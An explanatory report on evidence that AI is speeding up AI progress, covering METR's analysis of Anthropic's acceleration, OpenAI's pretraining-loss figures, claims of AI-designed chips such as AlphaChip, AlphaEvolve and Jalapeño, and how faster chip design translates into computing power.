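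METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different sets of benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version gave roughly a doubling. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That should move a reader somewhat towards 2, though it is hard to know how far.

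The baseline may also have been unusually slow, as METR warned. The baseline period began in March 2024, about six months before the first reasoning models came out. At Epoch AI's rates of 6 points a year before those models and 14 after, the baseline would average about 11.5 points a year. Continuing at 14 would then look like a 1.2-fold acceleration. Anthropic's trend before Mythos seems to have been fairly straight, so a slow baseline probably explains only a small part of the doubling.

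Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when METR compares its models with other companies' models rather than with Anthropic's earlier ones. Anthropic may have started behind, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Whether Anthropic was catching up matters for forecasting, because a company can't keep catching up once it is in front.

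Finally, the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut work. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. But the index can also miss progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI has been solving famous open problems. METR lists the index's tendency to understate real-world effects among the reasons its estimate could be too low.

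### How much of it AI caused

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is very uncertain and rests partly on eliminating other explanations. According to Rodriguez's summary of the argument, more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not easily explain why it lasted.

The timing fits too, since the faster pace began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their own areas a lot, and one credited promising discoveries to the fact that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The informal polls, in which staff reported an average uplift of about 12, are much weaker evidence.

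The argument from timing is weaker than it looks. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. If the pace has been roughly constant since October 2025, those other causes must have weakened at about the rate that AI's contribution grew, which is possible but would be a coincidence. Alternatively, the pace may still be rising, and METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently increased. It is also hard to separate cause from effect, because faster progress would itself produce a Claude that can code for hours.

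The 80% share attributed to AI also depends on the size of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that share leaves 0.2 of the old pace to other causes. If Ord is right that the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, and if other causes still add 0.2, then AI adds the remaining 0.2, which is half of the acceleration rather than 80%.

A better test would compare different areas of the research. If AI is the cause, progress should have sped up most in the areas where AI helps staff most. METR had survey results for each team and efficiency records for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which is roughly the data required for this comparison. Anthropic could publish the result as a simple ranking without revealing its methods.

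### OpenAI's index has hardly moved off trend

OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the ECI since August 2025, only 1.17 times Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the industry's frontier. Even that small difference may not be real, because iXBT reports that OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its version than on the original. A constant scoring advantage would not affect the rate of improvement, but one that grew with each new model would inflate it. A test for acceleration would compare OpenAI's current rate with its rate before August 2025 on the same index.

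The average of 16.4 over roughly fifteen months limits how much OpenAI could have accelerated. If its old rate was about 14 and then doubled to 28, it could have spent only two or three of those months at the higher rate. Either OpenAI's capabilities did not accelerate as Anthropic's did, or they began to do so only in the late summer of 2026, or its index misses some of the gains.

The third possibility deserves some attention, because another of OpenAI's measures changed dramatically.

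### Pretraining loss

Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts the next token of a text. Researchers test it on text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. At a loss of 0.99, the model gives the right token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of e^(−0.99), or 37%.

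The values below come from The Free Press Journal and from thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving major open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

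Loss has advantages over an index. It doesn't hit a ceiling as a benchmark does, and nobody has to decide which tasks count. It is also available before the company turns the base model into a product, so it can show a change earlier than test scores.

In the record that Pachocki published, loss hardly changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

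"Seven times faster" is misleading on its own. During the flat years, OpenAI's models learned to reason and to work as agents, and the ECI frontier rose by about 17 points in the last fifteen months of that period. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining. Anyone tracking only the loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024.

The ratio is also large because the earlier rate was low, and that rate depends on where the period starts. Much of the earlier fall was the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If METR had started the period with GPT-4, the ratio would have been far higher than seven.

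The fall is much more likely to mean that OpenAI's base models before 2026 were well short of what it could have trained than that the old process sped up sevenfold. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth should bring slower and slower falls. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would need to grow more than ten-million-fold a year for the loss to fall seven times as fast. A company can keep its base models small because they are cheaper to run, then later train bigger ones. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception during the flat years. This explanation fits OpenAI's view that the fall came mostly from long-term investment in research and compute, although the company adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

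Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a passage is 90, its loss per token is 0.90 when the passage is split into 100 tokens, but about 0.95 when it is split into 95 longer ones. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change could have hidden some improvement after GPT-4 and made the flat years look flatter than they were. It would not explain a steep fall among later models that share a tokenizer.

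Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's because it used the same tokenizer and the same test text. Other companies could avoid the tokenizer problem by measuring loss per byte of text, but they would still need a common set of text that none of them had trained on.

The fall in loss is compatible with the nearly unchanged index. Pretraining may have replaced later training as OpenAI's main source of progress without speeding up overall progress much, or the benefits of better base models may not have reached the test scores yet. With the numbers in the worked example, a doubling in the pace of progress that began with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would be clear on an index by about May 2027.

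## How to judge claims that AI is designing chips

Companies now regularly announce that AI has designed a chip or part of one. Some mean a program that arranges finished blocks on the silicon, and others an agent that turned a page of instructions into a complete small processor. Readers can't tell from most of these announcements whether better AI chips will arrive any sooner, which is what matters for the chip-design loop.

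### From an idea to a layout

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million. The work takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. It has seven main steps, and engineers often have to redo earlier ones.

1. **Architecture.** Engineers decide what the chip has to do well, how many arithmetic units and how much memory it needs, and how to connect them. Software can simulate the options, but people choose between them.
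2. **Logic description.** Engineers write code, often in a language called Verilog, that specifies what the circuits do on each tick of the clock. Chip designers call this code RTL (register-transfer level). Before language models, people wrote most of it by hand or reused blocks from earlier chips.
3. **Verification.** Engineers check that the logic does what it should. Software runs the simulations and can prove some properties mathematically, but people decide what to test and track down the cause of each failure. Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes over half of total spending.
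4. **Synthesis.** Software translates the code into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Commercial programs have done this since the 1980s.
5. **Placement and routing.** Software positions the macros (large ready-made blocks, such as memories) and up to millions of standard cells (small ones, such as single gates), then draws the wires. Routing has been automatic for decades. Engineers often still place macros by hand, and they spend a lot of time adjusting the software's settings and running it again.
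6. **Sign-off.** Software checks that signals arrive on time, that the chip won't use too much power and that the layout follows the factory's rules. Engineers fix whatever fails, which can mean rewriting the logic.
7. **Tape-out.** The company sends the layout to the factory, which makes the masks that print the circuits. For one of the newest manufacturing processes, a set of masks costs more than $30 million, and nobody can patch a bug in finished silicon.

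The big suppliers of chip-design software (Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens) added machine learning to their products in the early 2020s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Cadence and Synopsys had announced by 2024 that customers had completed hundreds of designs with these tools. AI has therefore been helping to design many chips for years, so the claim that it helped to design a particular chip is not by itself an early warning of transformative AI.

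How much a tool can save also depends on how the costs are divided. If verification takes half the budget, a tool that did all the other work for free would only halve the cost of a chip.

### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google's AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning for one part of placement: deciding where the macros go. It divides the chip area into a grid and places the macros one at a time. A simpler program then positions the standard cells in clusters. The resulting layout gets a score that combines estimated wire length, how densely the parts are packed and how congested the wiring will be. AlphaChip adjusts its neural network to make high-scoring choices more likely, and starts again.

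The score is a proxy for what engineers care about, such as a layout's speed and power. Measuring those means routing all the wires, which would take far too long after every attempt.

Engineers can also pre-train AlphaChip on other chip blocks before using it on a new one. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that on Ariane, an open-source processor, a pre-trained version took 6 hours to reach a quality that a version without pre-training approached after 48.

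Google used AlphaChip to lay out 10 blocks of its TPU v5e AI chip, 15 blocks of the TPU v5p and 25 of the next generation, Trillium. It later used AlphaChip for seven blocks of Axion, a general-purpose processor. Goldie and colleagues say that with each TPU generation, AlphaChip handled a larger share of the blocks and beat human experts by a wider margin.

Those three TPUs taped out between August 2020 and October 2022. Whatever AlphaChip contributed to them is already part of the baseline, so its use in TPUs cannot be evidence that progress has sped up since.

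### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's researchers published the method in *Nature* in June 2021 and said that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Critics soon argued that simulated annealing, a much older method, did better. Simulated annealing moves blocks around at random and keeps changes that improve the layout. Early on, it also keeps some that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

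An internal Google study made this argument in 2022, but a Google committee decided that the experiments did not support its conclusions, and the company did not publish it. A group led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng reported similar doubts in 2023 after rebuilding the method from Google's partial release. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, then drew on both studies in a 2024 critique in *Communications of the ACM*. He alleged selective reporting and other bad research practices in the *Nature* paper. *Nature* investigated, conducted a second peer review and published an addendum in September 2024, but did not retract the paper.

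Goldie and colleagues say that Markov offered no evidence of misconduct. They also accuse him of failing to disclose that he had co-written the internal study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Their objections to the 2023 experiments are more useful to an outsider, because other researchers could test them:

- Cheng's group did not pre-train AlphaChip at all.
- It used a twentieth as many of the processes that gather training experience, and half as many graphics processors.
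- It stopped training too early.
- It tested old manufacturing processes (45 and 12 nanometres), while Google works at 7 and below.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) have since revised their study to answer these points. They took the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, gave it twice the recommended amount of training and ran about ten times as many experience-gathering processes as before. They also added designs for a 7-nanometre academic design kit and routed every layout with commercial software to measure real results instead of the proxy.

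The results below are for BlackParrot, an open-source four-core processor, in the 7-nanometre kit. The timing shortfall is the total amount by which signals arrive late across the chip. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Who placed the macros | Wire length | Timing shortfall | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
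| Cadence's commercial placer | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
| Human experts | 6.5 m | 357 ns | under 12 hours |

This is one of AlphaChip's worse results. On the smaller Ariane processor in the same kit, its timing was better than both rival programs' but worse than the human experts'. Over nine test cases, AlphaChip had better timing than annealing in six but longer wires in seven. It needed far more computing than either rival program in all nine.

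The human layout of BlackParrot had a worse proxy score than AlphaChip's, 1.19 against 0.91, but only a quarter of the timing shortfall. In a separate test on 30 layouts of Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found almost no correlation between proxy score and timing. Goldie and colleagues reply that a weak correlation is normal in machine learning, and that the earlier study looked at only one old design. The problem remains in newer placement systems. According to *DiversePlace* (2026), most of those based on reinforcement learning optimise estimates of wire length and check the timing only afterwards.

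Goldie and colleagues also thought it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software that came out years later. Cheng and colleagues therefore reran one design with three successive versions of Cadence's placer, beginning with version 19.1, and got very similar results.

Google has evidence that outsiders cannot check. In a blind test in May 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied, and it produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. Software licences prohibit publishing the details, and Cheng and colleagues say that Google's data and code were still not fully available in November 2025.

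Both sets of results could be right. AlphaChip may do well on TPU blocks, which resemble the blocks it was trained on, and badly on unfamiliar processors. Google had a strong reason not to put poor layouts into chips it spends billions on. But the public evidence doesn't support a general claim that AlphaChip places blocks better than experts or good commercial software, and the test on TPU blocks is more than six years old.

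### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind coding agent behind the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, is more general than AlphaChip. It can improve any code that a program can score automatically. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A person supplies some working code, instructions and an evaluator, which is a program that tests and scores new versions.
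2. Language models read samples of earlier code and propose changes.
3. The system compiles each new version and runs the evaluator on it.
4. Correct versions with the highest scores go into a database, and the models draw on them for the next round. The system also keeps some variety in the database, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

The models can make any number of bad suggestions because the evaluator discards them, so the method suits problems where checking is quick and reliable. Arithmetic circuits are a good example, since software can often prove that two versions of a circuit always give the same answer. The method is much less suited to designing a whole chip architecture, because nobody has a quick and reliable way to score one.

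In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had rewritten the Verilog for an already highly optimised circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices, removing bits the circuit didn't need. The new version passed verification, and Google added it to a forthcoming TPU. The announcement does not give the savings in area or power.

AlphaEvolve cut training time by 1% by making a single kernel 23% faster, according to Google Cloud. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The 1% saving is worth about two or three days of ordinary progress.

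Google DeepMind's update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the agent as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the agent found better rules for what a chip should keep in its cache, a small, fast memory; comparable work had previously taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says it also proposed a "counterintuitive" circuit that went into the silicon of the next TPUs. This may be the same circuit reported in 2025.

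AlphaEvolve's move from a trial to regular use is the most important part of the update, because the gains could now recur with every chip. Google has not said how many circuits it has improved, or whether the new TPU took less time to design than the last one.

### Agents that write the logic

Language-model agents can work on the expensive early steps of writing and verifying the logic, as well as on the layout. *ASIC-Agent* (Allam, Mansour and Shalan, 2025) describes an academic system with separate agents for writing the code, verifying it and producing the layout.

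The start-up Verkor has publicly demonstrated the most complete AI chip design process. In December 2025 its agent, Design Conductor, received a 219-word specification for a simple processor. It wrote and reviewed a design proposal, wrote code and tests for each module, and checked the whole processor against Spike, a standard simulator for processors of this type. It then used ordinary layout software, and rewrote the logic when signals arrived late. After 12 hours it had a finished layout.

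The processor ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, short of the 1.6 GHz Verkor had requested, and its benchmark score was about the same as that of a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody had manufactured the processor and that the academic design kit only models a 7-nanometre process. The design is also a textbook one, with many public examples that the underlying models may have seen in training.

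The agent sometimes treated Verilog as if it ran line by line like ordinary software, and once reasoned that deleting lines of code would make the circuit faster. It recovered from these mistakes because the timing software gave it accurate feedback. It also depended heavily on the specification. When Verkor left out a target for how many clock cycles each instruction should take, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor.

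Version 2, which used models released in April, followed in May 2026 and showed a big improvement in about four months. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave the agent an algorithm, published about a year earlier, that compresses the memory a language model uses while it writes. In 80 hours the agent designed an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units and fitted it to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verkor knew of no existing hardware for this algorithm, so the agent had nothing to copy.

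The accelerator is meant to save memory when a model handles long texts, but the full-model simulation covered only 64 tokens of context because Verkor lacked the servers for more. Human review was the main bottleneck, while verification and timing used the most computing. Human teams also spend the most money on those two tasks.

These designs are also tiny. The first processor covers about 0.003 square millimetres without its caches, and Verkor estimates the accelerator at 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process. The largest AI chips use dies of about 800 square millimetres. The gap in difficulty is smaller than the gap in area, since big AI chips repeat the same block many times, but connecting those blocks and supplying them with data is a large part of the work. Verkor predicts that agents will let teams tape out the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months, but nothing it has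 published comes close to demonstrating this.

Other projects follow a similar pattern. Tom's Hardware reports that two human architects at Architect Labs wrote a specification, and the company's AI then wrote and verified the logic and produced the firmware, all in under two weeks. That chip also exists only on an FPGA. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a competition in which students used a language model to write and revise their logic. Eleven designs passed sign-off for manufacture in an old 130-nanometre process, but mentors and professional engineers had to finish nine of them. The organisers say that the model did not design a correct chip by itself.

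### Inside Nvidia

Nvidia's best-known example is redrawing its library of up to 3,000 standard cells, which it has to do every time it moves to a new manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports that a single graphics processor can now do this overnight. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* quotes Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, as saying the results are better than human designs.

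Eight people working for ten months is 80 person-months. If 300 people spend two years on a chip, that is 7,200 person-months, so the saving is about 1% of the work. The saving per chip is even smaller if several chips share the library. The saving could still matter if the rest of the team had to wait for the library.

The program, NVCell, is also older than the headlines suggest. In an earlier Neowin report, Dally said that two graphics processors could do 92% of the cells in a few days, leaving people to do the other 8%. The recent news is therefore about an improvement to an existing tool.

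Another Nvidia system, PrefixRL, designs adders and similar circuits. Dally says its "bizarre" layouts are 20–30% better than human ones, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. He also says AI is still a long way from designing a chip without people.

Faster computers also speed up chip design, without any AI. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* reported that two widely used verification programs ran 1.5 times as fast on Nvidia's new processors. Since verification is the most expensive step, this speedup may save as much as some of the more impressive AI results.

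### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom, runs finished models rather than training new ones. It is the strongest case so far because real chips exist and OpenAI claims that AI shortened the whole project. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, probably the fastest such project ever, and that its models accelerated "parts of" the work.

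The nine months began when the engineers started writing logic code, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor* puts the usual time for a design from scratch at 18 to 24 months. Nine months is at least 50% shorter than that, but 16 months is only about 10% to 33% shorter. The usual figure is given without a starting point, so it is unclear which comparison is right.

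AI is also only one of several possible reasons for the speed. Broadcom reuses a lot of logic from one customer's chip to the next. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) says OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed connectivity and other parts. Shan and colleagues take the speed as proof that AI accelerates chip design, but they also credit a very good team, plenty of money and pragmatic decisions.

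The models that helped with Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, were from 2025 and were much weaker than today's. If they already saved many months, the second chip should take noticeably less time than the first. Comparing the two development times would be far more informative than anything OpenAI has published about Jalapeño, provided that both are measured from the same starting point.

OpenAI's results on individual circuits are more specific. With AI's help, engineers improved one multiplier by 56% over a human design and made the whole matrix unit 10% smaller. OpenAI has not fully explained what the 56% measures or under what conditions. The lower figure for the matrix unit is expected because the multiplier is only one part of it, and the saving as a share of the whole chip must be even smaller.

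OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the finished chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia systems on three public models. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's lab, though they think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would be a fairer comparison. These results show that Jalapeño is a good design, but not how good it would have been without AI. OpenAI has never claimed that AI came up with the architecture.

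### Ricursive Intelligence

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to speed up the chip-design loop. In its launch statement, the company promised AI that accelerates "every stage" of design (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). Within two months of the launch, investors valued the company at $4 billion. It had no commercial chip and no public benchmarks at the time, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*.

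Engineers normally split a chip into dozens of blocks and optimise each separately, as AlphaChip does. Ricursive wants to optimise the whole chip at once. In October 2026, Goldie described what would become possible if designing a chip took a week, such as custom chips for uses too small to justify one today, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026).

Designing a chip in a week would have to include verifying it. But Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* reports that Ricursive's product starts from logic that engineers have already written and verified, and covers everything from synthesis to sign-off. If that is still the plan, most of the cost of designing a chip would remain even if Ricursive succeeded completely.

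### Questions to put to a claim

AlphaChip's results passed peer review at *Nature*, but outsiders still needed years and a model that Google released later to test them properly. The figures for AlphaEvolve, NVCell, Design Conductor and Jalapeño come from the companies' own reports, talks and announcements. These figures may well be accurate, but readers have to find out for themselves what they leave out.

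**Which step did AI do?** AlphaChip takes hours to arrange the macros within a block, after people have done the architecture, the logic and most of the verification. Infobae describes it as taking hours to produce chip designs that take human teams months or years. Press reports often make this mistake, which can make a saving of a few weeks look like one of years.

**What was the AI compared with?** "Better than human designs" means little unless the human designers were experts with enough time and the best commercial software. The comparison should also use final measurements of speed, power and area, because proxy scores can mislead. On the BlackParrot processor, the human layout had the worst proxy score, which was a poor guide to its final results.

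**Has a factory made the chip?** Architect Labs projects that its chip would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer, but the chip hasn't been made. Simulations can miss faults that appear only in silicon, and testing a design on an FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) cannot show how fast or efficient the final chip would be.

**Did the whole project get shorter?** Suppose a chip takes 24 months: 4 for architecture, 12 for logic and verification, 6 for layout and 2 for sign-off. If AI cuts the layout to a week, the project takes a little over 18 months, which is only about 1.3 times as fast. The real saving would probably be smaller, because teams begin the layout before they finish verification. They may also use the spare time to improve the chip instead of finishing early. OpenAI's engineers were still making major changes on the day they froze Jalapeño's logic.

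**Did people still verify it?** An agent that writes both the logic and the tests can misread the specification the same way in both, and the chip will pass its tests despite the error. Checking against Spike, a reference written by other people, protected Verkor's first processor from this. A truly new chip has no ready-made reference, so the designs that would matter most for AI progress are also the hardest to check without people. If a company paid $30 million for masks based on an agent's verification alone, that would be much stronger evidence of its confidence in AI than any announcement so far.

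## How faster chip design turns into more computing power

A finished chip design adds to a company's computing power only after a factory makes the chips, other suppliers provide the memory, and the company has a building with enough electricity to run them. AI design software barely affects these steps, so they limit how soon faster design work can increase computing power and by how much.

### From tape-out to a working data centre

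The public timeline for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is nearly complete. Its design went to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, in November 2025, a step called tape-out. In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) announced that engineering samples were running AI models in the lab at their intended speed and power. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom had begun shipping the chip by September, and TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reported that OpenAI planned to start using it by the end of the year. Working samples were therefore running about seven months after tape-out, shipments began within about ten months, and use was planned within about thirteen.

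**Fabrication.** TSMC builds up the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer. In 2021, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put the time this takes at about three months for the 5-nanometre process and much longer for the 3-nanometre one, which has more steps. TSMC may have become quicker since. AI design tools don't shorten this stage, because a wafer goes through the same machines however quickly engineers designed the circuits.

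**Memory and packaging.** Packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. For Jalapeño, packaging fitted within the seven months, but obtaining the memory can take far longer. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of work by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives a lead time of one to two years for high-end memory, so a company may have to order it before finishing the design. AI tools can help only indirectly, by finding a design that needs less memory.

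**Testing.** Engineers run the first samples, look for faults and adapt their software to the chip. A serious fault can mean making new masks and manufacturing the chip again, which adds at least three months. AI design tools matter more here than at any other stage after tape-out, because better verification before tape-out could prevent that delay. Coding agents can also help write the software and trace faults.

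**Volume production.** The factory repeats the first two steps on a large scale. A chip designed for a new manufacturing process may also have to wait until that process is ready. Trial production generally starts about a year before high-volume production, according to SemiAnalysis, and faster chip design does not shorten that year.

**Installation.** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for several months between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips. AI design tools are not involved in this stage either.

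**Power.** *The IEA Weighs in* gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines. Renewable power plants take one to five years to build, and transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Companies start these projects long before the chips exist, so the electricity supply delays a new chip only if it is late, but that delay can exceed all the others combined.

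### What halving the design time achieves

Suppose design takes 24 months and everything after it takes 15, slightly longer than OpenAI planned for Jalapeño. The whole cycle then lasts 39 months. If AI halves the design time, the cycle falls to 27 months, or 31% shorter. Even if design took no time at all, the cycle would still last 15 months.

A company that waited for each chip to enter service before starting the next would improve its chips noticeably faster on the new cycle. If each generation did twice as much computing per dollar, performance per dollar would grow by a factor of 2^(12/39) = 1.24 a year on the old 39-month cycle and 2^(12/27) = 1.36 a year on the new 27-month cycle.

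However, chip companies start designing the next chip before they finish the current one. A company that needs 24 months to design a chip but wants a new one every 12 months keeps two teams at work and starts a new design each year. If AI halves the design time, one team can do the work of two. The company saves money, but customers still get a new chip every 12 months.

A chip company with two design teams could keep both and release a chip every six months instead of every year. Each generation would then have half as long to earn back the cost of its design and masks, and customers would have to adapt their software and servers twice as often. Finishing a design early also doesn't make the next manufacturing process available any sooner. TSMC's 3-nanometre chips began shipping about two and a half years after its 5-nanometre ones. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026)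 found that all the main families of AI chip were moving to that 3-nanometre process in 2026.

Jalapeño shows that designing a chip quickly doesn't necessarily bring the next one out sooner. OpenAI says it designed the chip in nine months, but the next version is not due until 2028, with yearly updates after that, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. An established chip company can release new versions about once a year without AI by using overlapping teams.

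Faster design still helps when the interval stays the same. In the example, chips entering data centres would come from designs begun 27 months earlier instead of 39, so they would contain newer ideas and fit current AI models better. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Starting from ideas a year newer could therefore raise performance per dollar by at most about 49%, and probably much less, since part of the yearly improvement comes from better factories. The company would gain this only once, because cutting another year would leave no time for design.

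### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them by the end of July.

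So the world's supply of new computing shows no sign of accelerating. The largest AI developers can still speed up their own growth in computing power by taking a bigger share of that supply. According to Epoch AI's figures, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown even faster, 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

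These rates can't all continue. If a company now buys a tenth of the world's new AI computing power, and its purchases grow 4.1-fold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share rises 1.64-fold a year and would reach the entire supply in under five years. Epoch AI expects growth at the top companies to depend more directly on total chip production once their share is much larger, which could slow progress in capabilities. AI-assisted chip design might then only keep training compute growing at its old pace.

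### What holds it back

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, says data centres are being held back by delays in connecting to the grid and by shortages of advanced packaging, memory and power equipment. The IEA expects the shortages to last for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support, and the IEA does not expect companies to build them all. In an earlier 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA predicted that high-bandwidth memory would stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

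In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the main bottleneck was instead TSMC's supply of 3-nanometre wafers. They thought that packaging was easing, but that TSMC had run out of factory space for more equipment and would need about two years to catch up. By August, TSMC was adding 3-nanometre capacity two to three months ahead of expectations, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, since a larger supply of wafers would shift the bottleneck back towards packaging and memory.

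AI chips have also been using wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and laptops. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. With that shift, the same factories would produce about 1.4 times as many AI wafers, but the gain couldn't be repeated because hardly any other customers would be left to displace.

A limited supply of memory can cancel out part of the benefit of a better chip. Nvidia's Rubin carries 50% more high-bandwidth memory than the original Blackwell chip. With a fixed supply of memory, Nvidia could make only two thirds as many Rubins as Blackwells, so total computing power would rise only if each Rubin were more than 1.5 times as fast as a Blackwell.

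On the other hand, scarce wafers make good design more valuable, because a company that can't buy more wafers at any price can only get more computing power from TSMC by getting more out of each wafer. A design that does 20% more work on the same area of silicon is then worth as much as 20% more factory capacity, provided there is enough memory and power. Limited factory capacity is therefore a reason to expect the effect of faster design to be delayed, but not to expect it to be small.

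### Better chips or simply more of them?

Growth in total computing power is the product of growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. The total grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so spending must grow 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68-fold. On a logarithmic scale, performance per dollar accounts for about 44% of the growth and spending for the rest. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the improvement in performance per dollar is 36% to 66% a year, so its share could be anywhere from a third to just over half. The estimates also cover slightly different periods.

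An observer who knows how many chips of a single product were shipped can estimate how much of the growth in computing power came from better chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip was therefore about 2 / 1.65 = 1.21 times as powerful, so most of the growth came from more chips.

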